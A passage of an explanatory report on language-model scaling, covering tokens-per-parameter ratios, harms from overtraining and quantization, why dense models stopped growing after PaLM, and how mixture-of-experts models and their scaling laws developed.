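Kimi K2 is a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The Trinity figures come from the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, and the last two rows come from DeepSeek's report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

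The active ratio suits questions about compute because it describes how the developer divided the compute budget between parameters and tokens. It also relates to the cost of running the model, since the arithmetic for each generated token depends on active parameters. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 400 tokens per active parameter, compared with 214 for Llama 3 70B, so its developer put more of the compute budget into tokens.

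The total ratio is more useful for questions about data, such as how much text there was per stored parameter. It matters for repeated passes over the data, because Jha and colleagues found that sparse models with more stored parameters suffer more from repetition. In a sparse model such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, most stored parameters train on less text than the token count suggests. Most of each layer's parameters are in 384 interchangeable blocks, called experts, and each token passes through six of them. An average expert therefore trains on 6/384 of the 33 trillion tokens, or about 520 billion, whereas every parameter in Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion.

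Neither ratio can be compared with the Chinchilla rule, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it only to dense models. DeepSeek-V3 has 22 tokens per total parameter and DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 21, but these figures are not evidence that DeepSeek followed the rule.

### What the ratios leave out

**Closed models.** The tables cover open models and a few older closed ones, because the leading companies publish too little about their newest models. The survey by Huang and colleagues has the same limit. Companies that sell access to their models may well choose different token-to-parameter ratios from those that release weights, but the published figures can't show whether they do.

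The ratios count every token the model processed, including repeats. GPT-2's dataset had about 10.7 billion tokens for 1.5 billion parameters, or 7 distinct tokens per parameter. Epoch AI's compute estimate implies about 20 passes over that text, or roughly 140 tokens processed per parameter. Most recent reports do not give the number of passes. Huang and colleagues calculate that a typical dense model of 1 to 10 billion parameters would still have had 260 distinct tokens per parameter if its developer had made four passes. In their experiments with a 134-million-parameter model, four passes over the same text were worth 3.0 to 3.9 passes over fresh text.

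**Tokens used after pretraining.** Developers usually report only pretraining tokens, but they then train the model further, for example on instructions paired with good responses. *Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026), which describes a one-person project, gives one of the few complete accounts. It lists 805 billion tokens of pretraining for each of two small sparse models, 18 billion to extend the length of text they can handle, and 200 billion of fine-tuning. The later stages made up 21 percent of the total. For the smaller model, with 0.46 billion active parameters, including them raises the ratio from about 1,750 to 2,220 tokens per active parameter. A large company's proportions could be quite different.

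### Whether very high ratios do harm

More pretraining keeps improving the pretrained model, though by less each time. In the experiments of Huang and colleagues, doubling the training text for a model with 134 million parameters (excluding embeddings) from 12.5 to 25 tokens per parameter lowered its loss by 0.093, while doubling it from 200 to 400 lowered the loss by 0.034. Any harm would appear later, when developers modify the pretrained model.

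Springer and colleagues tested how the amount of pretraining affects fine-tuned models, using copies of the one-billion-parameter OLMo-1B that its developers had saved throughout pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the copies improved steadily with more text. After fine-tuning to follow instructions, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens, about 3,000 per parameter, did up to 3 percent worse on a test of following instructions than the copy trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2 percent worse on some reasoning and question-answering tests. It performed about as well as a copy trained on 1.5 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues call this decline "catastrophic overtraining".

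They found no such effect in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. But that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, far below the level at which the smaller model got worse. The result therefore does not show whether the effect occurs in a model like Llama 3 8B, which was trained on 1,875 tokens per parameter.

The saved copies also came from a single run in which the learning rate was falling, so they differed in more than the amount of text. Springer and colleagues therefore pretrained models of 15 million to 90 million parameters from scratch on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, each with its own complete learning-rate schedule. They then added random noise to the finished weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained for longer, and beyond some point the extra damage outweighed the benefit of the extra text. Fine-tuning had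 a similar effect. A lower fine-tuning learning rate reduced the damage but also limited how much the model could learn from the new examples.

Later work supports the finding and suggests that developers can lessen the harm. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) connects the harm to a known tendency of long training to leave a model in a "sharper" state, where small changes to the weights alter the loss more. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) reports that longer pretraining can make OLMo models less stable when fine-tuned on math problems. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) tested switching gradually from pretraining text to instruction examples and, separately, mixing some pretraining text in throughout fine-tuning. Both methods reduced the loss of performance from overtraining, so an abrupt change of data seems to cause part of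 the problem.

The other common modification is quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits so that the model needs less memory. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained models of 30 million to 220 million parameters on 1.5 billion to 26 billion tokens, then rounded the weights from 16 bits to fewer. They fitted the resulting increase in loss as:

increase in loss = C × (D^a / N^b) × e^(−P/c)

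D is the number of tokens, N the number of parameters and P the number of bits per weight after rounding, while C, a, b and c are fitted constants. Since a and b are similar, the damage from rounding grows roughly as a power of the tokens-per-parameter ratio, and it grows exponentially as the number of bits falls. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model trained on more text stores more information in each weight, so rounding destroys more of it.

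When a model of a given size is quantized to few enough bits, extra pretraining eventually makes the quantized version worse. At more moderate settings, more text still helps, but less than it would without rounding. Developers can instead round the weights during training so that the model adapts to the coarser values, but *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) found that the error from rounding still rose with the number of training tokens.

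The quantization experiments by Kumar and colleagues reached high ratios of tokens to parameters only with very small models. The highest ratio in their main experiments was 867, for a model with 30 million parameters trained on 26 billion tokens, and they used their formula to extrapolate to ratios of about 100,000. Their results make it plausible that quantizing a model like Llama 3 8B to very low precision would harm it, but they did not measure this harm at that size.

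## Why the largest dense models stopped growing after 2022

No widely used dense model has clearly passed the 540 billion parameters of Google's PaLM, published in April 2022. The table lists PaLM and some of the largest dense models described since.

| Model | Developer | Date | Parameters (billion) | Share of PaLM's size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 540 | 100% |
| Falcon-180B | Technology Innovation Institute | September 2023 | 180 | 33% |
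| Nemotron-4 340B | NVIDIA | June 2024 | 341 | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 405 | 75% |
| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral AI | July 2024 | 123 | 23% |
| Pangu Ultra | Huawei | April 2025 | 135 | 25% |

The list covers only published designs, so a larger dense model could exist without outsiders knowing.

One published model is larger than PaLM. *52B to 1T* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes enlarging a 52-billion-parameter model to 102 billion parameters and then to a trillion. The trillion-parameter model is probably dense, because the *Tele-FLM Technical Report* (2024), which covers the 52-billion version, announced plans for "larger-scaled dense models". Li and colleagues offered the model as a starting point for further research, but it has had little use since.

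Developers had the computing power to train larger dense models. Epoch AI lists training compute of 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for PaLM and 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B. Meta therefore used 15 times as much compute on a model three-quarters the size of PaLM, and trained it on 20 times as many tokens.

In a December 2024 article, Erdil gives four reasons why leading models shrank: the switch from Kaplan's scaling law to Chinchilla's, demand for AI products after ChatGPT, reasoning at run time, and synthetic data. He treats distillation as part of the response to that demand.

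### The switch from Kaplan's law to Chinchilla's

For the same training compute C, the Chinchilla rule gives a much smaller optimal parameter count than Kaplan's law. The Chinchilla optimum is √(C/120) parameters, and this formula can be used to estimate how long the change of rule alone could have kept dense models from growing.

| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | Size under the Chinchilla rule (billion) | Actual size (billion) |
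|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 144 | 540 |
| Nemotron-4 340B, 2024 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 387 | 341 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 563 | 405 |
| Grok 3 (xAI), 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 1,710 | undisclosed |

PaLM had almost four times as many parameters as was optimal for its training compute. A dense model of its size, 540 billion parameters, is optimal only at about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 14 times the compute used to train PaLM. With compute growing fivefold per year, leading developers would reach that level a little over a year and a half after PaLM, near the end of 2023.

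The change in scaling law can therefore explain most of the halt until about 2024. The two largest dense models of that year are slightly smaller than the rule suggests, but the rule is imprecise. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that a scaling law fitted to Meta's own data gave 402 billion parameters as the best size for the company's training budget. Meta's largest dense model was close to that size, so Meta did not shrink it to make it cheaper to run.

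By 2025 the same rule would have justified a dense model of well over a trillion parameters. No company is known to have built one for general use, so the later part of the halt needs another explanation.

### The cost of serving a model

Answering users' requests with a popular model can cost more than training it, and both costs rise with the number of parameters. A developer can therefore save money by overtraining, which means training a smaller model on more tokens until it performs as well as a larger one.

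Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, add the cost of serving to the Chinchilla calculation. Serving needs only the forward computation, so it takes two operations per parameter per token instead of six, and the total is:

total compute = 6 × N × D + 2 × N × S

Sardana and colleagues fix the loss a model must reach, then look for the number of parameters N and training tokens D that reach it with the least total compute. That total includes both training the model and serving S tokens over its lifetime, where S counts users' prompts as well as the model's answers.

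Suppose a developer wants the quality of a 70-billion-parameter model trained according to the Chinchilla formula and expects to serve 10 trillion tokens.

1. The 70-billion model needs 4.26 trillion training tokens. Training takes 1.79 × 10²⁴ FLOP and serving 1.40 × 10²⁴, for a total of 3.19 × 10²⁴.
2. A model with 41.6 billion parameters reaches the same loss with 7.92 trillion training tokens. Training takes 1.98 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 10 percent more.
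3. Serving the smaller model takes only 0.83 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the total is 2.81 × 10²⁴, or 12 percent less.

Serving each token takes 57 billion fewer operations, so the savings offset the extra training operations after about 3.3 trillion tokens. The next table gives solutions to the same equations for other amounts of use, with the loss held constant.

| Tokens served (trillion) | Best size (billion parameters) | Training tokens (trillion) | Tokens per parameter | Compute saved compared with the 70-billion model |
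|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 4.3 | 61 | none |
| 1 | 63 | 4.8 | 76 | 0.4% |
| 10 | 42 | 7.9 | 190 | 12% |
| 100 | 23 | 24 | 1,060 | 50% |

The best model shrinks to a third of its original size as use rises to 100 trillion tokens. These volumes are realistic, since OpenAI's models together would produce 10 trillion tokens in about 75 days at the reported 2024 rate of 100 billion words per day.

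The first row has 61 tokens per parameter instead of 20 because Sardana and colleagues used the constants of the original Chinchilla fit, which Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected. The argument is no weaker with the corrected constants, which give a best size of about 33 billion parameters for 10 trillion served tokens. This is because the 70-billion-parameter model needs less training under the corrected fit, so serving makes up more of the total.

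Operation counts also leave out that chips are much less efficient at generating text than at training. Sardana and colleagues assumed that chips run at 50 percent of peak speed while training and reading prompts, but at 1 percent while writing answers. At the prices they used, and with cheaper chips for serving, an output token costs roughly six times as much as a training token. For 35.1 billion requests, again about 10 trillion tokens, the cheapest model has 21.5 billion parameters and costs $23.8 million to train and serve, compared with $51.5 million for the 70-billion-parameter model.

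The 1 percent figure is at the pessimistic end because providers can process many requests together. At 10 percent, an output token would cost less than a training token, and the best size would be between 21.5 and 41.6 billion parameters.

To test whether small models keep improving at such high ratios, Sardana and colleagues also trained 47 models, with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. Loss kept falling, which counts against an earlier suggestion that a model below about 30 percent of the Chinchilla size can never match the larger model's performance. However, only the 150-million-parameter model went beyond 1,000 tokens per parameter. The gains were also smaller than a formula fitted to ordinary ratios predicts, so the best sizes are probably somewhat larger than those in the table.

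The calculation assumes that developers can predict demand before training and that models of equal quality get equal use. Sardana and colleagues note that a smaller model may get more use because it responds faster.

### Memory size and bandwidth

The speed of a large dense model depends on how fast its chips can read memory. The chips must read every weight to generate one token, and they cannot start the next token until they finish, because each token depends on the one before.

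NVIDIA's H100, a common chip for this work, has 80 gigabytes of memory and can read about 3.35 terabytes per second. A server with eight of them has 640 gigabytes and reads 26.8 terabytes per second. With each weight stored in one byte, that limits a dense model to the following speeds for one user:

| Parameters (billion) | Memory for weights (gigabytes) | Maximum speed (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|
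| 70 | 70 | 383 |
| 405 | 405 | 66 |
| 540 | 540 | 50 |

Real speeds are lower because the chips also have to exchange data. Providers usually batch requests, so reading the weights once produces a token for each of many users. This makes each token cheaper but does not raise the speed limit for any one user. Adding chips raises that limit, but exchanging data then takes up more of the time.

The low utilization in Sardana and colleagues' cost estimate has the same cause. With one user, a chip performs two operations for each byte it reads, so an H100 would perform about 6.7 trillion operations per second, 0.3 percent of its peak for one-byte numbers.

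Memory must also hold the keys and values that attention computes for every earlier token in a conversation. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, and each stores a 1,024-number key and a 1,024-number value per token. At two bytes per number, that is about half a megabyte per token, or 68 gigabytes for a conversation of 131,072 tokens. With the weights stored at one byte each, a server with eight H100s has room for about three such conversations. A 540-billion-parameter dense model of the same design would leave room for one.

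NVIDIA ran into a memory limit with a sparse model. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the version with one-byte weights takes up about 540 GiB (a GiB is about 1.07 gigabytes) of the 640 GiB on an eight-H100 server, leaving roughly 10 GiB per chip for everything else. The model has an optional component that drafts several tokens ahead to get around the limit of generating one token at a time. Adding it to the one-byte version would require a second server. NVIDIA instead released a version with four-bit weights, which fits on one.

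Some developers choose a model's size so that it fits on a particular chip. NVIDIA designed Nemotron-4 15B to be the best general-purpose model that fits on a single A100 or H100, according to the *Nemotron-4 15B Technical Report* (2024).

### Distillation

Distillation means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. In the simplest version, the small model trains on text generated by the large model as if it were ordinary data. Developers with access to the large model's internals can also train the small model to match the large model's probabilities for every possible next token. These probabilities show which other tokens were nearly as likely, as well as which token came next.

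Erdil thinks OpenAI and Anthropic probably distilled GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from larger models. He infers this from the two models' speed, price and quality, and neither company has confirmed it.

Small models have become much better. The smallest model to score above 60 percent on the MMLU exam questions had 70 billion parameters in March 2022 (DeepMind's Chinchilla) and 3.8 billion in 2024 (Microsoft's Phi-3-mini), a reduction of about 18-fold. Scientific American overlooks Chinchilla and gives the 2022 figure as 540 billion, which would make the reduction about 140-fold. Microsoft trained Phi-3-mini partly on text written by other language models, and its result fits Erdil's account. But Microsoft also filtered the web text heavily and trained on many more tokens per parameter than DeepMind used for Chinchilla, so distillation cannot explain all of the improvement.

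Distillation explains why companies serve smaller models, but someone must still train the large teacher model first. In 2025, Meta previewed Llama 4 Behemoth, a very large sparse model, and described it as a teacher for its smaller Llama 4 models. Distillation may therefore have made large models less visible to the public without stopping their growth.

### Reasoning at run time and synthetic data

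Since late 2024, developers have trained many models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. If a model writes ten reasoning tokens for each token the user sees, as in Erdil's example, a 400-token answer takes 4,400 tokens. At the maximum speeds above, a dense model with 405 billion parameters would need 67 seconds to generate them, and one with 70 billion would need 11 seconds. Before reasoning models, a provider only needed to generate text as fast as a person could read it.

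Longer outputs also increase the number of tokens served, which favors smaller models. In the serving calculation, going from 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens reduces the best size from 42 billion to 23 billion parameters. However, that calculation measures quality only by pretraining loss, and a small model may make poor use of a long chain of reasoning. Erdil expects larger models to gain more as the reasoning budget grows, because small ones may lose coherence or miss the patterns that hard problems depend on. Very long reasoning on difficult problems may therefore favor large models.

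Developers can also use more compute without enlarging the model by generating synthetic training data. If a model with N parameters generates ten candidate tokens for each one its developer keeps for training, generating them takes 10 × 2N operations and training on the one kept takes 6N. Each training token then takes 26N operations instead of 6N, which is more than four times the compute for the same model and number of training tokens. Erdil compares this with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which learned from games it played against itself.

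This cause has the weakest support in public evidence. Developers rarely report how much compute they use to generate data, so outsiders cannot tell how much of that compute would otherwise have gone into larger models.

### Which causes persist

The switch to the Chinchilla rule can happen only once, and Erdil thought that demand probably surged faster after GPT-4 than spending on serving would grow later. But the evidence so far does not suggest that the pressure has eased. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports a June analysis by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla, which found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

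He expected reasoning and synthetic data to keep working for longer, since not all the leading companies had fully adopted them in 2024. However, chips with more memory and faster access to it let providers run larger models at the same speed and price.

The halt is confined to dense models if all parameters are counted, but not if only those used on each token are counted. DeepSeek-V4-Pro stores three times as many parameters as PaLM, the largest dense model, but uses less than a tenth of PaLM's number on each token. A provider's chips therefore have far less memory to read per token. This gives developers a strong reason to make their largest models sparse, and may be the main reason that large dense models have not returned.

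### Omdia's figure of 5 percent per year

The market research firm Omdia claims that the parameter counts of frontier models have grown by only about 5 percent per year since 2021, after growing more than 100-fold between 2019 and 2021. The May announcement, carried in BizTechReports' *Frontier AI model growth slows as “small” models scale up* (2026), does not specify which models Omdia counted or whether it counted total or active parameters.

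Omdia's earlier statements suggest that it counts the total parameters of the largest model of any design. Omdia wrote in *AI data center chip demand to reach 151bn in 2029*, published in 2024, that the biggest models had not grown since January 2021. Google published Switch Transformer that month. It is a sparse model with 1.6 trillion parameters and, according to *Trillions of Parameters*, a 2021 review from DeepLearning.AI, the first published work to exceed a trillion. Omdia's analyst Alexander Harrowell wrote in a later e-book that no company had released a larger model since GPT-4 in 2023.

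Growth of 5 percent per year from 1.6 trillion parameters would give about 2 trillion by early 2026, a plausible size for the largest known sparse model. The dense record does not fit Omdia's figure, because it has not risen since PaLM. If Omdia counts total parameters, its figure is not evidence about dense models and depends on guesses about closed models such as GPT-4. The e-book also dates the 100-fold growth from 2018, a year earlier than the 2026 announcement does.

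Harrowell attributes much of the slowdown to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by using other software. Agents can improve their results with tools that run on ordinary processors, so they depend less on a larger model. This may help explain why models have stayed small recently, but it cannot explain why growth slowed in 2021 and 2022, before agents were widely used.

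## Sparse models and the return of growth in total parameters

Dense models stopped growing after PaLM, but sparse models kept growing. Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion total parameters, about five times as many as PaLM. It uses 104 billion of them on each token, fewer than GPT-3 used in 2020.

### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

Each layer of a dense Transformer has an attention block and a feed-forward block. A sparse model usually keeps the attention block but replaces the single feed-forward block with many, called experts, each with its own weights.

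1. A small matrix called the router multiplies the token's list of d numbers and produces one score for each expert.
2. The computer picks the k experts with the highest scores.
3. Those experts process the token, and the others do nothing.
4. The computer weights the experts' outputs by their scores and adds them up.

Suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.1 and −1.0, and k is 2. The first two experts process the token. A common way to turn their scores into weights is to raise e to each score and divide by the sum of the two results, which gives 7.39/10.11 = 0.73 and 2.72/10.11 = 0.27. The layer's output is 0.73 times the first expert's output plus 0.27 times the second's.

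The experts specialize during training, which adjusts the router's weights together with all the others. Developers don't assign them subjects. This process can easily go wrong because only the chosen experts learn from a token. An expert that happens to get more tokens early on improves faster, which raises its scores and brings it still more tokens. Without some correction, a few experts process most of the tokens and the other experts' parameters are wasted.

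Uneven loads also waste hardware. Developers spread the experts over many chips, and all the chips must wait for the busiest one. If one chip receives twice the average number of tokens, the others are idle about half the time.

The early remedy was to cap the number of tokens an expert could process. With 4,096 tokens, 64 experts and one expert per token, the average load is 64 tokens, and a cap 25 percent higher allows 80. Tokens beyond an expert's cap skip the experts in that layer. Developers also added a penalty for uneven loads to the training loss, but a strong penalty sends tokens to underused experts instead of the ones best suited to them.

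DeepSeek-V3 relies mainly on a different method, which adds a small adjustable bias to each expert's score when picking the top k but not when weighting the outputs. After each training update, the method lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones by a fixed step. *DeepSeek-V4* reports a step of 0.001 and a very small added penalty for extreme imbalance within a single passage. In the first three layers of DeepSeek's V4 models, a fixed function of the token's identity chooses the experts, so those layers need no learned router.

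Moonshot changed the method again for Kimi K3, which has 896 experts in each sparse layer. According to Moonshot's Kimi team (2026), the new method calculates the allocation directly from the distribution of router scores. This removes the step-by-step corrections and a setting that was sensitive to tuning.

### Counting the parameters of one layer

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has a width of 7,168. Each of its experts has three matrices with an inner width of 3,072, for a total of 3 × 7,168 × 3,072, or 66.1 million weights. Each layer has 384 routed experts, which the router chooses among, and one shared expert that processes every token.

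| Part of one feed-forward layer | Stored (million) | Used on each token (million) |
|---|---|---|
| Routed experts (384 stored, 6 used) | 25,367 | 396 |
| Shared expert | 66 | 66 |
| Router (384 × 7,168) | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 25,436 | 465 |

The layer stores 25.4 billion parameters and uses 1.8 percent of them on each token. Across 61 layers, that is 1,552 billion stored and 28 billion used. DeepSeek reports 49 billion active parameters for the whole model, so about 21 billion must be in attention, embeddings and other parts that every token uses. Adding these to the stored parameters gives 1.57 trillion, which matches DeepSeek's rounded total of 1.6 trillion.

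The same sum can be used to check the sizes of the two largest models of 2026. Some press reports put Alibaba's Qwen3.8 at 3.5 trillion parameters, but Alibaba's model card and announcement both give 2.4 trillion, with 95 billion active. The layer sizes on the card agree with the 2.4 trillion figure. For Kimi K3, the press figure of 2.8 trillion is correct, and its model card gives the dimensions.

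| | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Qwen3.8 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights per routed expert (million) | 66.1 | 50.3 | 33.0 |
| Routed experts per layer | 384 | 512 | 896 |
| Routed experts used on each token | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| Layers with experts | 61 | 92 | 92 |
| Parameters in all routed experts (billion) | 1,547 | 2,371 | 2,723 |
| Total parameters, as published (billion) | 1,600 | 2,400 | 2,800 |
| Active parameters in routed experts (billion) | 24 | 46 | 49 |
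| Active parameters, as published (billion) | 49 | 95 | 104 |

Kimi K3's experts are small because they work on a compressed version of each token's list, with 3,584 numbers instead of the full 7,168.

In all three models, the routed experts hold nearly all of the total parameters but only about half of the active ones. Doubling the number of experts per layer while keeping k the same would nearly double the total, but the active count would rise only by the extra rows of the router. Total parameters can therefore grow with little additional compute.

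### The trillion-parameter models of 2020 and 2021

Google built the first very large sparse Transformers. GShard, a translation model from 2020, had 600 billion parameters and used two experts for each token. Switch Transformer followed in January 2021 with 1.6 trillion parameters, and simplified the design mainly by using only one expert per token. GLaM, from December 2021, had 1.2 trillion parameters, of which 97 billion were active for each token. It outperformed GPT-3 on average across 29 language tasks when prompted with zero or one example, and Google reported that training it used about a third as much energy as training GPT-3.

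Yet Google's next flagship, PaLM, was dense. Google did not publish a single reason for this choice, but sparse models had several known weaknesses at the time.

Sparse models were weak for their total parameter count. In 2021, Artetxe and colleagues at Meta compared a sparse model with 1.1 trillion total parameters to a dense one with 6.7 billion that needed the same compute per token. The sparse model was consistently better, but by an amount that varied greatly between tasks. At smaller scales, sparse models could match dense ones with about a quarter of the compute. This advantage shrank as the models grew, and it did not hold to the same extent after fine-tuning.

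Large sparse models also needed far more memory than the chips of the time could easily provide. At 16 bytes per parameter, training a model with 1.6 trillion parameters takes 25.6 terabytes, or the full memory of 800 of NVIDIA's 32-gigabyte V100 GPUs. Running the trained model at two bytes per parameter would take 100 of these GPUs, compared with 11 for GPT-3.

Another weakness was how little text each expert was trained on. The largest Switch model had 2,048 experts in each sparse layer and used one per token, so the average expert learned from 1/2,048 of the tokens. Even 500 billion tokens, more than most developers used in 2021, would have given each expert only about 240 million.

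In 2022, Clark and colleagues at DeepMind fitted scaling laws and calculated that the advantage of sparse models over dense ones would disappear once the models were large enough. But they had trained every model on the same 130 billion tokens. In 2024, Krajewski and colleagues varied both the length of training and the size of the experts, and found that sparse models kept their advantage as they grew. The pessimistic result thus depended on holding tokens fixed while parameters rose, which put large sparse models at a particular disadvantage.

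### The return of trillion-parameter models

Sparse models came back in late 2023, when the French company Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B, which has eight experts per layer and uses two of them for each token. GPT-4, released earlier that year, is also sparse according to outside reports. The table includes GLaM for comparison.

| Model | Developer | Date | Total parameters (billion) | Active parameters (billion) | Active share |
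|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLaM | Google | December 2021 | 1,200 | 97 | 8.1% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Mistral | December 2023 | 47 | 13 | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | DeepSeek | May 2024 | 236 | 21 | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 671 | 37 | 5.5% |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (preview) | Meta | April 2025 | about 2,000 | 288 | 14% |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | April 2025 | 235 | 22 | 9.4% |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | July 2025 | 1,040 | 32 | 3.1% |
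| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 2026 | 1,600 | 49 | 3.1% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | 2,800 | 104 | 3.7% |
| Qwen3.8 | Alibaba | August 2026 | 2,400 | 95 | 4.0% |

Behemoth has 288 billion active parameters, more than any other model in the table. Meta previewed it while it was still training but never released the weights. In May 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had postponed the release because its engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. The New York Times reported in July that leaders of Meta's new AI laboratory had discussed abandoning it.

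Other developers passed a trillion parameters without trouble on that scale. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes pretraining on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike, a sudden jump in the model's error that can ruin a training run. Alibaba also passed a trillion parameters later in 2025, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-Max*, which does not give the active count. In October 2026, Mistral published the weights of Large 4, which has about a trillion parameters (Stanciuc, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, 2026). Kimi's launch post for K3 calls it the first open model of its size and claims that Moonshot's models were the largest open ones for nine of the preceding twelve months.

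Smaller models are often still dense. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open models with dense versions of up to 32 billion parameters and two sparse versions, with 36 billion and 375 billion total parameters. The smaller sparse version uses 4 billion parameters on each token. It takes up little more memory than the 32-billion-parameter dense model but needs about an eighth of the computation per token.

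Parameter totals from different sources can differ slightly, even for a model with published weights. *Beyond Query Memorization* (2026), a paper on choosing between language models, lists 671 billion parameters for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 685 billion for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. DeepSeek gives 671 billion for V3.2. The extra 14 billion parameters are probably in a component that predicts tokens beyond the next one, which DeepSeek includes in its published files but leaves out of its stated total.

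### What changed between the two waves

**Smaller experts.** In the early models, each expert was as large as a complete feed-forward block. DeepSeek's researchers proposed a design called DeepSeekMoE, which splits each expert into smaller ones and uses proportionally more of them for each token. A layer with 16 experts that uses two per token can combine them in 120 ways. If each expert is split into four and the layer uses eight of the resulting 64, there are 4.4 billion possible combinations. The total and active parameter counts stay the same apart from a slightly larger router, but the model can match its computation much more closely to each token. GLaM, which used two of 64 experts per token, had 2,016 possible combinations in each layer, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro has about 4.3 trillion.

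The same design adds shared experts. Every token needs some general processing, such as basic grammar, which each routed expert would otherwise have to learn separately. K2-Horizon's sparse models also follow this design and keep ordinary dense feed-forward blocks in their first three layers. Qwen3.8 has one shared expert per layer and Kimi K3 has two.

DeepSeek's engineers still ran into loss spikes when training the V4 models. Restarting from an earlier copy of the weights helped only temporarily. They traced the spikes to extreme values in the expert layers, which routing seemed to make worse. One fix was to cap the values inside each expert. Another was to choose the experts for each batch of text using a slightly older copy of the weights, so that the router and the rest of the network no longer changed in lockstep. The second fix made training about 20 percent slower while it was on,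 so the software turned it on only after a spike and turned it off again later. The engineers say they do not fully understand why either fix works.

Training on more text also helped. By the earlier estimate, the average routed expert in DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on about 520 billion tokens, roughly 2,000 times as many as an expert in the largest Switch model would have processed in a 500-billion-token run.

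**Memory and fast links between chips.** DeepSeek stores the routed experts of its V4 models at four bits per weight, but those of V4-Pro still take up about 774 gigabytes, more than the 640 gigabytes of memory in a server with eight H100s. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.4 terabytes in the same format and would need 18 H100s to hold them.

Kimi recommends running K3 on 64 or more linked chips, far more than the weights alone require, because experts use chips efficiently only when many users are served together. If a provider runs DeepSeek-V4-Pro for 64 users at once, generating one token at a time for each, every layer processes 64 tokens. Each token uses six of the layer's 384 experts, so each expert processes one token on average. A chip must then read an expert's 66 million weights from memory to process a single token, which wastes most of the chip's arithmetic capacity. Serving thousands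 of users together spreads each read over many tokens.

Serving that many users takes many chips, if only to hold their conversations in memory. With 64 chips, each one can keep 14 of K3's 896 experts per layer and needs to read only those. In every layer, tokens must travel to the chips that hold their experts and back, so the chips need very fast links. A sparse model is therefore cheap to run mainly for a provider with many users and a large cluster. Someone who runs it for one user needs the same memory for the experts but uses only a small fraction of them at any moment.

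### Scaling laws for sparse models

The Chinchilla rule divides training compute between tokens and a single parameter count. A sparse model has separate total and active parameter counts, and its developer must also choose the number and size of its experts. Researchers have fitted several new scaling laws to cover these choices.

Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, fitted a single law for dense and sparse models that predicts loss from the numbers of active parameters, tokens and experts. They trained over 280 models with up to 2.7 billion active and 5 billion total parameters. They found that sparse models can be better than dense ones even when memory is the constraint, whereas most researchers had assumed that sparse models save compute but use more memory.

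A dense model with 5 billion parameters needs 6 × 5 billion = 30 billion operations for each training token. A sparse model that stores 5 billion parameters but uses only 1.25 billion for each token needs 7.5 billion operations. It takes up the same memory, but the developer can train it on four times as many tokens with the same compute. Using fewer parameters for each token raises the loss, while training on more tokens lowers it. A fitted scaling law can be used to estimate which effect is larger for a given compute budget.

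*Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), from researchers at Tencent and the University of Macau, reports 446 experiments that varied the number of total parameters, active parameters, training tokens and active experts, as well as the proportion of shared experts. The best share of active parameters fell as the total grew, so larger models should be sparser.

Several developers' model families fit this pattern. DeepSeek's active share fell from 8.9 percent in V2 to 5.5 percent in V3 and 3.1 percent in V4-Pro. The larger sparse K2-Horizon model uses 6 percent of its parameters and the smaller one 11 percent. In the Trinity family, the share falls from about 17 percent for the smallest model to 3 percent for the largest. Moonshot is an exception, with a share that rose from 3.1 percent in Kimi K2 to 3.7 percent in the much larger K3. Agreement with the law is weak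 evidence for it, because developers also choose these numbers to suit their chips and the cost of serving.

*Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), a theoretical analysis, concludes that under some conditions, adding experts mainly changes the constants in a scaling law, not the exponents. If so, adding experts gives a developer a better model at every level of compute, but the improvement from each tenfold increase in compute stays the same. To keep improving the model, the developer must still increase training tokens and active parameters together, much as the Chinchilla rule advises for dense models.

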